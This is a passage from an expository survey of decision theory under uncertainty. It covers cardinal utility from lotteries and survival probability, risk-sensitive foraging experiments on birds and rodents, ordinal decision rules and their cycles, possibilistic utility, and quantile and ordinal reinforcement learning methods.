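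These two answers settle the choice between A and B. By independence, the person can replace each intermediate state with an equally good lottery. A then becomes a lottery with a $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$ chance of the best state and a 40% chance of the worst. B becomes one with a $0.99 \times 0.9 = 89.1\%$ chance of the best state and otherwise the worst. Since both lotteries now have the same two outcomes, the person should choose B, which has the higher chance of the better one.

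The numbers 0 and 1 for the worst and best states were arbitrary. With 0 and 100, the second-best and third-best states would have utilities of 90 and 20, and with 32 and 212 they would have 194 and 68. All these scales lead to the same choices. On each of them, the step from the third-best state to the second-best is seven times the step from the second-best to the best. This means that someone who has the second-best state for sure would risk falling to the third-best for a chance of the best only at odds better than seven to one. But we can't conclude from the utilities 90 and 20 that the second-best state is 4.5 times as good as the third-best, because the zero could have been elsewhere.

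Continuity is a strong assumption when the worst state is death. Someone who would refuse every benefit that carries any added risk of death violates it, and no utility function of this kind represents their preferences. Hardly anyone chooses this way consistently, since people cross busy roads to buy coffee. Independence is also doubtful as a description of behaviour, because people violate it in well-known experiments. The theorem applies to people who meet its conditions, but it doesn't show that everyone does.

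Another way to get cardinal numbers is to rank differences directly, as Alt did. A person might judge that moving from state C to state B is exactly as large an improvement as moving from B to A, which puts B halfway between A and C. In 1955, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet set out conditions under which such judgements fix a scale except for the choice of zero and unit. But a system with few states may have no state exactly halfway between two others, in which case comparing differences only narrows down the numbers. Lotteries avoid this problem because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

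### From two outcomes to a number for every state

Distance from failure allows a shortcut, in which nobody has to answer questions about gambles. Suppose a process always ends in either failure or success, and nothing else about it matters. Let $h(s)$ be the probability of success from state $s$. Being in $s$ is then equivalent to holding a lottery that gives success with probability $h(s)$ and failure otherwise, and its expected utility is

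$$u(\text{failure}) + h(s)\left[u(\text{success}) - u(\text{failure})\right].$$

As long as success has higher utility than failure, by any amount, the expected utility of state $s$ rises with $h(s)$, the probability of success from $s$. Every such utility function therefore ranks states by their probability of success, and lotteries over states by their average probability of success. If we set the utility of failure to 0 and success to 1, $h(s)$ is the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility of being in state $s$. Ranking success above failure, together with the transition probabilities, thus gives every intermediate state a cardinal value.

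For the animal, let the reserve rise by one with probability $p$ each day and fall by one otherwise, until it reaches 0 (death) or 4 (permanent safety). The chance of reaching safety from reserve $i$ is an average over the two possible next days:

$$h(i) = p\,h(i+1) + (1-p)\,h(i-1), \qquad h(0) = 0, \quad h(4) = 1.$$

Rearranging this gives

$$h(i+1) - h(i) = \frac{1-p}{p}\left[h(i) - h(i-1)\right],$$

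so each step is $(1-p)/p$ times the one below it. If the reserve rises with probability 0.6, each step is two-thirds the size of the previous one. If it rises with probability 0.4, each step is one and a half times as large. The four steps must add up to 1, which fixes all the values:

| Reserve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching safety, $p = 0.6$ | 0 | 0.415 | 0.692 | 0.877 | 1 |
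| Chance of reaching safety, $p = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1 |
| Chance of reaching safety, $p = 0.4$ | 0 | 0.123 | 0.308 | 0.585 | 1 |

The order is the same in every row, but the sizes of the steps lead to different decisions. Suppose an animal at reserve 2 can gamble once, with equal chances of moving to 1 or 3, before it resumes normal foraging. When $p = 0.6$, gambling gives it a $(0.415 + 0.877)/2 = 0.646$ chance of reaching safety, which is worse than the 0.692 chance it has if it declines. When $p = 0.4$, gambling gives it a 0.354 chance, which is better than 0.308. When $p = 0.5$, the gamble makes no difference.

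This is because an ordinary day at reserve 2 is itself a gamble between 1 and 3. In a rich environment the animal moves up to 3 on 60% of such days, so a 50% chance of doing so is worse than an ordinary day. The same 50% chance is better than an ordinary day in a lean environment, where the animal moves up only 40% of the time. The value of a unit of fat therefore depends on what the animal can expect to happen next.

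Like any value function of the best policy, $h$ depends on the available actions as well as on the environment. If the animal in the lean environment could take the even gamble every day, it would always do so, and its chances from reserves 1, 2 and 3 would rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, making the steps equal.

The shortcut also works in reverse, since any utility function with a lowest and a highest value can be read as a probability of success. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. Imagine that the animal needs to meet a target reserve, but doesn't know what the target is. If the probability that the target is at most $s$ equals $u(s)$, the chance that a lottery $X$ meets it is

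$$\sum_s P(X = s)\,u(s) = \mathbb{E}[u(X)].$$

With the values for $p = 0.6$, the target is 1 with probability 0.415, 2 with probability 0.277, 3 with probability 0.185 and 4 with probability 0.123. The even gamble between 1 and 3 meets this target with probability 0.646, which is its expected utility.

On this reading, the states themselves need only an order, because whether a state meets a target depends only on how the two rank. The cardinal information is in the probabilities of the possible targets, since choosing those probabilities amounts to choosing the steps of the utility function. The animal's case is special because its environment supplies them.

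### Do foraging animals maximize survival?

Behavioural ecologists have tested a similar idea on animals. If natural selection has shaped an animal to survive, its willingness to gamble should depend on its distance from starvation. The simplest prediction is the energy budget rule, which David Stephens derived in 1981 for a small bird in winter. The bird can't feed at night, and it survives until morning only if its energy reserve at dusk exceeds a threshold $R$. It can choose between food sources with the same average yield but different variance.

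Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. If the reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of survival is

$$P(\text{reserve} > R) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A bird on a positive energy budget expects to end the day above the threshold ($\mu > R$), so raising $\sigma$ lowers its chance of survival. A bird on a negative budget ($\mu < R$) gains from a higher $\sigma$.

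For example, suppose the bird needs 100 units of energy. If it expects 110, its chance of survival is 84% with a standard deviation of 10, and 69% with a standard deviation of 20. If it expects only 90, the chances are 16% and 31%. The bird should choose the steadier food source when it expects 110 and the more variable one when it expects 90.

Economists would call the second bird risk-seeking, because it prefers a variable amount to a constant amount with the same mean. Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, points out that in another sense the bird is avoiding risk, since the variable option minimizes its probability of death. On a positive budget, the same option minimizes both the spread of outcomes and the chance of harm, but on a negative budget no option minimizes both.

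A classic test comes from Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*. Juncos are small songbirds, and these weighed about 19 g. Caraco kept each bird in its own aviary at 10 °C with ten hours of light. Under these conditions a bird needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate about 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 to find in the remaining 8.5 hours. Caraco then removed the food for a while and fed the bird at a fixed hourly rate during the experiment:

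| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by the end of the day at that rate (602 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 |

In each test, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, such as 3, while the other gave either of two numbers with equal probability, such as 0 or 6. Both stations gave the same number on average. The bird first made 24 forced visits to learn what each station offered, then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted a preference only if the bird chose the same station at least 18 of those 25 times.

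On a positive budget, the birds preferred the constant reward in 26 of 34 tests and the variable reward in 2. On a negative budget, they preferred the variable reward in 19 of 20 tests and never preferred the constant one. On a balanced budget, they had no preference in 16 of 30 tests, preferred the constant reward in 11 and preferred the variable reward in 3. This last result fits the rule, since a bird that expects to end exactly at the threshold survives half the time whatever the standard deviation. Two of the birds took part under all three budgets, so differences between cautious and bold individuals don't fully explain the switch in preference. However, the 84 tests involved only four birds.

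An earlier experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, published in 1980, also found a switch. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Caraco and colleagues fitted a utility function to the birds' choices. It was concave on a high energy budget, so each extra seed added less than the one before, and convex on a low budget, so each added more. The animal's values above are likewise concave when $p$ is 0.6 and convex when $p$ is 0.4.

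Later work has been much less favourable. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) reviewed 59 studies of how animals respond to variable food rewards. When the amount of food varied, animals most often preferred the constant option and were sometimes indifferent. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when experimenters changed the energy budget.

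Some results go the other way. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011), well-fed mice chose safe and variable supplies of sucrose equally often, but mice deprived of food or water strongly preferred the safe one. Rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) only partly fitted the rule. They avoided variable patches when food was plentiful, but treated variable and steady patches alike when it was scarce.

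Lim and colleagues defend a gradual version of the rule. They argue that selection can favour the better option only to the extent that it raises survival, and that this advantage shrinks quickly as the expected reserve moves away from the threshold. In one example, the threshold is 1 and the variable option has a standard deviation of 0.33. A bird that expects a reserve of 1.1 is 38 percentage points less likely to survive if it chooses the variable option over the constant one. The difference is about 6.5 points at an expected reserve of 1.5, and only 0.004 points at 2.3.

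The constant option ranks first in all three cases, but only a bird near the threshold has much reason to care. This could explain why many experiments found indifference, and why the negative results tended to involve larger species, which are in less danger of starving after one bad day.

The defence makes the rule harder to refute, since any preference is compatible with it when the stakes are small. It also doesn't explain why hunger would make mice consistently more cautious. And Houston and Rosenström point to a prediction that fails even if the stakes are high. A bird that needs a lucky find and doesn't get one falls even further behind, so under the rule a loss is never a reason to abandon the variable option. Yet rats, monkeys and people often repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss.

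These findings are evidence against the idea that animals calculate survival probabilities, or follow simple habits that lead to the same choices in the laboratory. They don't affect the mathematics of which choices would maximize survival under stated conditions. An animal might have habits that suit the wild but work badly in an experiment, where the future differs from anything its ancestors faced. Houston and Rosenström note that a prediction may fail because the experimenter misunderstood the animal's environment, not because the theory is wrong.

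### The choice of horizon

A survival probability requires a period, and changing the period can reverse a decision. Return to the animal whose reserve rises with probability 0.4, and count it as successful if it is still alive after a fixed number of days. The last column gives its chance if it first takes the even gamble between 1 and 3:

| Period | From reserve 1 | From reserve 2 | From reserve 3 | After the gamble |
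|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 3 days | 26% | 64% | 78% | 52% |
| 6 days | 19% | 38% | 68% | 43% |
| Until death or safety | 12% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

Over one day, reserve 2 is safe, so gambling is the worse choice. Over six days or more, gambling is better. Between those lengths, the better choice alternates with each added day, because the reserve moves by exactly one unit at a time. The length of the period can also change the ranking. Reserves 2 and 3 tie over one day but not over three.

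Ranking reserves by the probability of surviving forever doesn't remove the choice. If reserve 4 were not permanently safe and the reserve could keep rising and falling without limit, an animal with $p = 0.4$ would eventually starve from every starting point, so all reserves would tie at a survival probability of zero.

Houston and Rosenström describe the same dependence for the bird in winter. At dusk, energy has no value below the threshold and a constant value above it. Earlier in the day, its value follows a smooth S-shaped curve, because a bird below the threshold still has time to reach it and a bird above it may yet fall short. Variation helps on the lower part of the curve because that part bends upwards, and hurts on the upper part because it flattens. If the bird has to survive many more days, energy has steadily diminishing returns, because a bird that barely survives tonight starts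 tomorrow with almost no energy.

Low reserves are not always a reason to gamble. Autzen describes a 1991 model by John McNamara and colleagues in which an animal forages continuously and tries only to avoid starvation. When the animal loses energy on average, its best policy is to choose the variable option below some level of reserves and the steadier option above it. For some values of the model's parameters, that level is zero, so the animal should never choose the variable option.

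### When survival isn't the only good

The two-outcome construction ignores everything except success and failure, so it can leave out important factors such as predation. Predators that are equally dangerous wherever the animal forages don't change the policy that best avoids starvation, but if the richer patch is also more dangerous, the animal has to trade food against the risk of being eaten. Survival probability can still account for this trade-off, because starvation and predation both lead to death.

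Reproduction is different because it adds a good that survival alone doesn't measure. In a second model by McNamara and colleagues, an animal reproduces when its reserves reach an upper threshold, and its aim is to have as many offspring as possible over its lifetime. Now it should always choose the variable option when it loses energy on average. Even when it gains energy on average, it should take the variable option at high reserves, because it may die of other causes before it reaches the threshold. An animal that only avoids starvation would choose the steady option in the same position. (An animal that valued each further day of life, with later days discounted, would assign yet another set of values to its reserves.)

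With three outcomes, knowing their order and probabilities is no longer always enough to determine the choice. Houston and Rosenström give an example in which an animal's death is worth 0, surviving without reproducing is worth 5, and surviving and reproducing is worth 7. The animal can choose between three food sources with the same average yield. The constant source guarantees survival but never allows reproduction, so it is worth 5. The moderately variable source also guarantees survival and allows reproduction half the time, so it is worth 6. The highly variable source leads to death half the time and to survival and reproduction the other half, so it is worth 3.5.

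The moderate source ranks first for every utility function that respects the order, because it dominates both of the others. This could explain why rufous hummingbirds in one experiment preferred an intermediate amount of variation. But the order doesn't determine which of the other two sources is better. If surviving and reproducing were worth 12 instead of 7, the highly variable source would be worth 6 and beat the constant one. An animal without access to the moderate source would need to know whether surviving and reproducing is worth more than twice as much as surviving alone.

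## Decision rules that use only order under uncertainty

Stochastic dominance needs only the order of the outcomes, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Another ordinal rule compares every pair and ranks higher the option that is more likely to turn out better.

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, examined this rule. They describe a decision using a list of scenarios, exactly one of which is true. An act is an option that leads to some outcome in each scenario. Act $f$ ranks at least as high as act $g$ if

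$$P(f \succeq g) \geq P(g \succeq f),$$

where $P(f \succeq g)$ is the total probability of the scenarios in which $f$ does at least as well as $g$. Scenarios in which the two do equally well count on both sides, so $f$ ranks strictly higher exactly when it is more likely to do better than to do worse. Nobody has to say how much better one outcome is than another. The rule doesn't even need numerical probabilities if someone can say which of two sets of scenarios is more likely.

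### Preferences that form a cycle

Dubois and colleagues show with six scenarios that the rule can fail to produce a ranking:

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Act $f$ | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Act $g$ | 0 | −15 | 100 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act $h$ | −25 | 0 | −40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Act $f$ does better than $g$ in scenarios 1, 2 and 4, $g$ does better than $h$ in scenarios 1, 3 and 6, and $h$ does better than $f$ in scenarios 4, 5 and 6. Each set of scenarios has a total probability of 5/9, so the rule ranks $f$ above $g$, $g$ above $h$, and $h$ above $f$. Whichever act someone picks, the rule ranks another one above it.

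Only the order of the figures within each column matters here. Averaging the figures would avoid the cycle and put $g$ first, with 9.4 against 8.9 for $f$ and −1.1 for $h$. That ranking, however, depends on how far apart the figures are. Replacing −15 with −24 leaves the order of all the outcomes unchanged but puts $f$ first.

The cycle is the Condorcet paradox of majority voting in another form. Suppose there are nine voters, one for each ninth of probability, and each ranks the acts by how well they do in that voter's scenario. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but majorities of five to four prefer $f$ to $g$, $g$ to $h$, and $h$ to $f$.

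Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give a smaller example, which also works for the foraging animal. Suppose three kinds of weather are equally likely, and the animal's reserve at the end of the day depends on the weather and on the patch it chose:

| | Rain | Wind | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch $f$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
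| Patch $g$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Patch $h$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Patch $f$ beats $g$, $g$ beats $h$ and $h$ beats $f$, each with probability 2/3. Yet each patch leaves the animal at reserve 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The patches are therefore identical as lotteries, and an animal that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them whatever its utility function.

### What it takes to restore transitivity

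Dubois and colleagues avoid the cycle by replacing probabilities with a possibility ordering, which ranks scenarios by plausibility and treats a set of scenarios as being as plausible as its most plausible member. A set of implausible scenarios is therefore implausible, however many it contains. Act $f$ ranks above $g$ if some scenario in which $f$ does better is more plausible than every scenario in which $g$ does better.

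Strict preference is then transitive, but indifference isn't. Suppose three scenarios are equally plausible. Act A succeeds in scenarios 1 and 2, act B only in scenario 3, and act C only in scenario 1. B ties with both A and C, but A ranks above C.

In the six-scenario example, if plausibility follows the probabilities, scenarios 1, 4 and 6 tie for most plausible. For every pair of acts, each act does better in at least one of these three, so all the acts tie. If scenario 1 is even slightly more plausible than every other scenario, the ranking is $f$, $g$, $h$, regardless of the outcomes in the other five. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the method either decides very little or leads to very risky decisions.

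They illustrate the risk with an omelette, an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The numbers rank the outcomes from worst to best:

| | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 (six-egg omelette) | 1 (nothing to eat) |
| Break it into a cup first | 5 (six-egg omelette, cup to wash) | 3 (five-egg omelette, cup to wash) |
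| Throw it away | 2 (five-egg omelette, good egg wasted) | 4 (five-egg omelette) |

The rule recommends the bowl if the egg is more likely to be fresh, and throwing the egg away if it is more likely to be rotten. If the cook has no opinion, all three acts tie. The rule never ranks the cup above both other acts, although the cup is the sensible choice for a cook in serious doubt. With only two scenarios, the rule gives the same advice whether it uses probabilities or a possibility ordering. At a 51% chance that the egg is fresh, it recommends risking the whole meal to avoid washing a cup, because it doesn't account for how much worse losing the meal is.

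Fargier and Perny prove that any decision rule meeting four conditions must rank two acts $f$ and $g$ by comparing the likelihood of the scenarios in which $f$ does at least as well as $g$ with the likelihood of those in which $g$ does at least as well as $f$. Such rules can differ only in how they compare likelihoods. The main condition, Qualitative Independence, is that the ranking of two acts depends only on which of them does better in each scenario. The other three are that every act is at least as good as itself, that any two certain outcomes are comparable, and that outcomes rank the same way in every scenario that matters.

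Transitivity removes most of that freedom. If strict preference is transitive and at least three outcomes have different ranks, there is a single predominant set of scenarios. An act that does better in every scenario in this set ranks higher, whatever happens in the others. If act $f$ does better than act $g$ in even one scenario in the set, $g$ can't rank above $f$. Social choice theorists call this structure an oligarchy. Under complete ignorance the set contains every scenario, so the rule can rank two acts only when one does at least as well as the other in every scenario.

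If the ranking is also complete and indifference is transitive, the most plausible scenario decides between any two acts that don't tie in it. The next most plausible scenario matters only if they tie in the first, and so on. The first scenario is like the dictator in Arrow's theorem, with scenarios in place of people. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three kinds of weather have this structure, because each exceeds the sum of those below it. The animal then chooses patch $f$ because $f$ does best in the rain.

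### Putting plausibility and preference on one scale

These results assume that the likelihood of scenarios and the quality of outcomes have separate scales. Possibilistic utility puts them on one ordinal scale. Let $u(f(w))$ be the rank of the outcome of act $f$ in scenario $w$, and let $n(w)$ be the implausibility of that scenario, placed on the same scale. It is lowest for a fully plausible scenario and highest for an impossible one. The pessimistic value of an act is then

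$$v(f) = \min_{w} \max\{\, n(w),\; u(f(w)) \,\}.$$

A bad outcome lowers an act's value only to the extent that its scenario is plausible. If the cook knows nothing about the egg, both scenarios are fully plausible and each act is worth its worst outcome, which is 1 for the bowl, 3 for the cup and 2 for throwing the egg away. The cook therefore uses the cup. If a fresh egg is fully plausible and a rotten one less so, the choice depends on how implausible a rotten egg is. The cup is still best when that implausibility is below 3 on the scale, the cup and the bowl tie between 3 and 5, and the bowl is best above 5.

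The formula uses only order, but it needs outcomes and plausibilities ordered in a single list. The cook has to judge whether a rotten egg is more implausible than a five-egg omelette with a cup to wash is good, and it is hard to say what such a judgement means. Fargier and Perny give an example in which the ranking of two acts depends on such judgements. One act gives the best of four outcomes in the more plausible scenario and the worst in the other, while the alternative gives the second-best and third-best. Moving all four outcomes up the combined list, without changing their order relative to each other, reverses the ranking of the acts.

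*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 1998) generalizes this approach to other measures of confidence and shows that it replaces the average in expected utility with a median. Suppose a driver takes a route that causes a short delay if the road is clear and a long one if there is a jam. The value of the route is the median of the value of a short delay, the value of a long delay, and the driver's confidence that the road is clear, all measured on the common scale. A confident driver values the route as if the short delay were certain, and a driver with very little confidence values it as if the long delay were certain. In between, the value of the route equals the driver's confidence.

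These criteria can violate Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which scenarios where two acts have the same outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. For example, if two acts both lead to the worst possible outcome in one fully plausible scenario, their pessimistic values are equally low, however much better one of them does in every other scenario.

### Counting ordinal rewards over time

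Another approach, suggested by Fargier and Perny, is to rank acts by how likely they are to do at least as well as a chosen reference act. This can't produce a cycle, because each act has its own likelihood of meeting that standard. But it violates Qualitative Independence, because the ranking of two acts also depends on how each compares with the reference.

Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, applies a similar idea to decisions over time. The transition probabilities are known, but the rewards are only ordered levels, $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_n$, so adding them makes no sense. Weng instead counts how often each level occurs along a history and discounts each occurrence by its delay:

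$$N_k = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, [\text{the reward at step } t \text{ is } r_k].$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose each day of an animal's history has one of three levels: dead, hungry or fed. The animal is fed for two days and then dies. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the count is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for fed and 8.1 for dead. Every infinite history has the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. Dividing by the total gives a distribution over levels, 19% fed and 81% dead. A policy's expected counts give a distribution in the same way, so comparing two policies from a given state means comparing two distributions.

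Weng's model treats the reward levels as ordinal, but not time or probability. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, being fed and hungry on alternate days gives almost the same distribution over reward levels as a coin toss between always being fed and always being hungry. Someone who cares whether the bad days all fall on one unlucky animal can't express that preference in the model.

Stochastic dominance settles some comparisons between these distributions but leaves too many policies unranked. Weng therefore considers two further rules. One uses a reference distribution and scores a policy by the probability that a random draw from its distribution is at least as good as an independent draw from the reference. If the policy's distribution gives level $i$ a share of $f_i$, and the reference gives level $j$ a share of $\tilde f_j$, the score is

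$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \tilde F_i, \qquad \tilde F_i = \tilde f_1 + \dots + \tilde f_i.$$

This is an average in which level $r_i$ has the value $\tilde F_i$. The reference determines these values, so solving the problem means solving an ordinary MDP with them as rewards. This is again the target interpretation of expected utility, applied to rewards over time.

Suppose the reference is the animal's present policy, under which it is dead 10% of the time, hungry 70% and fed 20%. The three levels have values of 0.1, 0.8 and 1. The step up to each level equals that level's share in the reference, so the step from dead to hungry is 3.5 times the step from hungry to fed. If the reference is instead hungry 20% of the time and fed 70%, the two step sizes are swapped. Death therefore weighs heavily only when the reference is often just one level above it.

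A uniform reference gives every level the same probability, which makes the steps in value between adjacent levels equal. A designer who numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on and maximizes the expected sum is therefore maximizing the probability of doing at least as well as a uniform draw from the levels. Weng sees this as a new interpretation of ordinary rewards, but acknowledges that it replaces the difficulty of choosing numbers with the difficulty of choosing a reference.

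### Medians, quantiles and rare failure

Weng's other rule ranks policies by the $\tau$-quantile of their distribution, for a fixed probability $\tau$. The quantile is defined here as the highest level that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least $1 - \tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, this is the median. A quantile depends only on the order of the levels, and it never ranks a dominated policy above the one that dominates it. Small changes in the probabilities usually leave it unchanged, so it is robust but also insensitive to many differences between policies.

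Suppose only the animal's reserve at the end of the day matters, and it can choose between three patches:

| | Dead | Reserve 2 | Reserve 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 49% | 0% | 51% | 3 |
| Patch B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Patch C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |

The median ranks A above B, although the animal dies almost half the time under A. It also ranks A equal to C, even though C dominates A. Weng suggests breaking such ties by maximizing the share of outcomes better than the quantile, but A and C would still tie because neither ever produces an outcome better than reserve 3.

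Lowering $\tau$ to 0.05 corrects the choice between these patches, but the rule still misses rarer failures. A 4% chance of death with reserve 3 otherwise still ranks above a guaranteed reserve of 2. Once the chance of death exceeds 5%, the quantile is death, so a patch with a 6% chance of death ties with one that has a 90% chance. The stochastic viability kernel uses the same cutoff, since a state belongs to the kernel at 95% if some policy has a 5% quantile above failure. A quantile rule therefore limits the probability of failure, but it does not favor reducing that probability further, and it cannot distinguish between options that all exceed the limit.

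The best choice can also depend on where the animal starts. Weng gives an example with three levels, in which two policies are available at one state. From the starting state, the animal reaches the state with the two policies half the time. Otherwise it has a 60% chance of the low level and a 40% chance of the middle one.

| | Low | Middle | High | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, from the later state | 48% | 0% | 52% | High |
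| Policy B, from the later state | 38% | 62% | 0% | Middle |
| Policy A, from the start | 54% | 20% | 26% | Low |
| Policy B, from the start | 49% | 51% | 0% | Middle |

At the start, a plan to follow policy B has the better median, but if the animal reaches the later state, policy A has the better median. Both plans give the same distribution if the animal never gets there, so this reversal violates independence, one of the conditions behind expected utility. Weng proves that, for any fixed starting state, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state maximizes the quantile. An ordinary MDP has a single policy that is best from every state, but under the quantile criterion there may be none.

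*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) applies quantiles to the value of a whole history instead of to the rewards along the way. To find the best $\tau$-quantile, the algorithm guesses a target and computes the policy most likely to reach it. If the probability is at least $1 - \tau$, it raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it. With 1,000 possible outcomes, halving the range each time takes ten rounds. Each round maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 for histories that meet the target and 0 for all others. Maximizing a quantile therefore amounts to maximizing the probability of avoiding failure, where failure means missing the target and the target is adjusted until the best achievable probability matches $1 - \tau$.

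### Experiments from 2016 to 2019

The experiments with these rules are now mainly of historical interest, since they used small problems and early learning methods. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm that learns a policy while adjusting the target. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and changes the target more slowly than these estimates. The task was a model of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, with up to 15 questions, three forms of help and the option of leaving with the money won so far.

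With $\tau = 0.3$, the contestant should aim for the highest prize it can reach with a probability of at least 70%. In runs of 1 million and 10 million steps, the estimated probability of reaching the target approached 70%, and the target settled at about the fourth outcome from the bottom. This showed the algorithm could find a quantile, but Gilbert and Weng didn't compare its play with that of a contestant who maximizes expected winnings. They also had to assume that the contestant sticks to the original plan, even if another plan later offers a better quantile.

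*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) modifies a planning method that simulates many continuations of a game and averages the results for each action. In a platform game, a player using the original method may stand still in front of a gap because the deaths after failed jumps lower the average for jumping. The ordinal version rates each action by its Borda score, which is its average probability of beating each other available action, with a tie counting as half a win. The ordinal version jumps if jumping leads to a better result more often than to a worse one.

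The ordinal version can also select the less risky action. Suppose one action has produced results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another has produced 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher mean, 0.4 against 0.3, but the ordinal version selects the second because it has the higher result in six of the nine possible comparisons.

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the methods on seven video games with four limits on the number of simulated moves, for 28 problems in all. They tuned each tree-search method separately for each problem and played every setting 40 times. The ordinal version had an average rank of 1.9, where 1 is best, compared with 3.1 for the usual averaging method and 3.0 for YOLOBOT, a specialized program that had won several competitions. Its advantage was statistically significant over the other tree-search methods but not over YOLOBOT.

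The Borda score had mixed results in games where random events could kill the player. In Boulderchase, it won 50% of games with a limit of 1,000 simulated moves, compared with 32.5% for averaging, but at the highest limit it won 62.5%, compared with 75% for averaging. It also took 3 to 20 times as long to compute as an average, and a limit on simulated moves doesn't account for that extra time.

The averaging method needed numbers, so Joppen and Fürnkranz assigned the bottom third of the scale to lost games, the middle third to unfinished ones and the top third to won ones. They note that another assignment would have changed the method's results. The experiment therefore compares the ordinal rule with averaging based on one reasonable set of numbers, not the best one.

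The ordinal method also assigns numbers to results. A result's value is the share of the other actions' results that it beats, plus half the share that it ties with. This is a reference-point model with the other available actions as the reference, so the values change from one position in the game to the next.

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, used the same score for learning. Their algorithms record the discounted frequency of each reward level after each action and choose the action most likely to beat a random alternative. They tested the algorithms on CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). They compared them with Q-learning and a deep Q-network, which estimates the values with a neural network. They ran each baseline with both the original rewards and a version in which they subtracted the lowest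 reward and divided by 100.

With Q-learning on CartPole, the ordinal version reached the maximum score of 200 sooner than the versions with original and altered rewards. On Acrobot, it learned more slowly than the version with original rewards, but both won about 30% of episodes after 10,000 episodes of training. With neural networks on CartPole, the ordinal and original-reward versions both scored close to 150 after 160 episodes, while the altered-reward version stayed below 100. All three were comparable after 1,000 episodes. On Acrobot, after the same number of episodes, the ordinal and original-reward versions won nearly every episode, and the altered-reward version won 60%. The ordinal network took about twice as long to compute on Acrobot.

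These results show that the ordinal versions could match well-chosen rewards on two simple tasks. They don't show what happens when the rewards are wrongly spaced, because subtracting a constant and dividing by 100 leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards unchanged. The baselines did worse because the rewards were shifted and rescaled, which can affect how an algorithm learns and, when episodes vary in length, which policy is best.

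Zap and colleagues argue for ordinal rewards partly with a medical example, in which cured patients shouldn't compensate for a death. But their score allows this compensation, since a treatment that cures 99% of patients completely and kills 1% beats one that always cures partially, because its outcome is better with probability 99%. They suggest that a policy could avoid the lowest level, which would require an additional rule.

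### Choosing which ranks to optimize

More recent methods return to numerical rewards but let the designer choose which part of their distribution matters. Several methods from 2025 train a model to maximize the best result in a group of attempts. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, generalize this to any rank. Their method, OrderGrad, considers groups of $k$ attempts, sorts the rewards in each group from lowest to highest as $R_{(1)}, \dots, R_{(k)}$, and maximizes

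$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j R_{(j)}\right],$$

where the designer chooses the weights $\alpha_j$. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on the highest rank rewards the best attempt, putting it on the middle rank rewards a typical one, and putting it on the lowest ranks guards against bad results. Earlier algorithms could optimize some of these objectives. OrderGrad adds a single estimate of how to change the policy that is correct on average for any choice of weights and costs little more than sorting the rewards.

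Parmas and colleagues trained two language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and rewarded the two best attempts out of four. Over five benchmarks, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct was 9.2 percentage points higher for the smaller model and 2.2 points higher for the larger one than with GRPO, a standard method that maximizes the mean reward. Rewarding the two best attempts instead of only the best one raised the chance that a single attempt was correct by 5.7 and 1.8 points, respectively.

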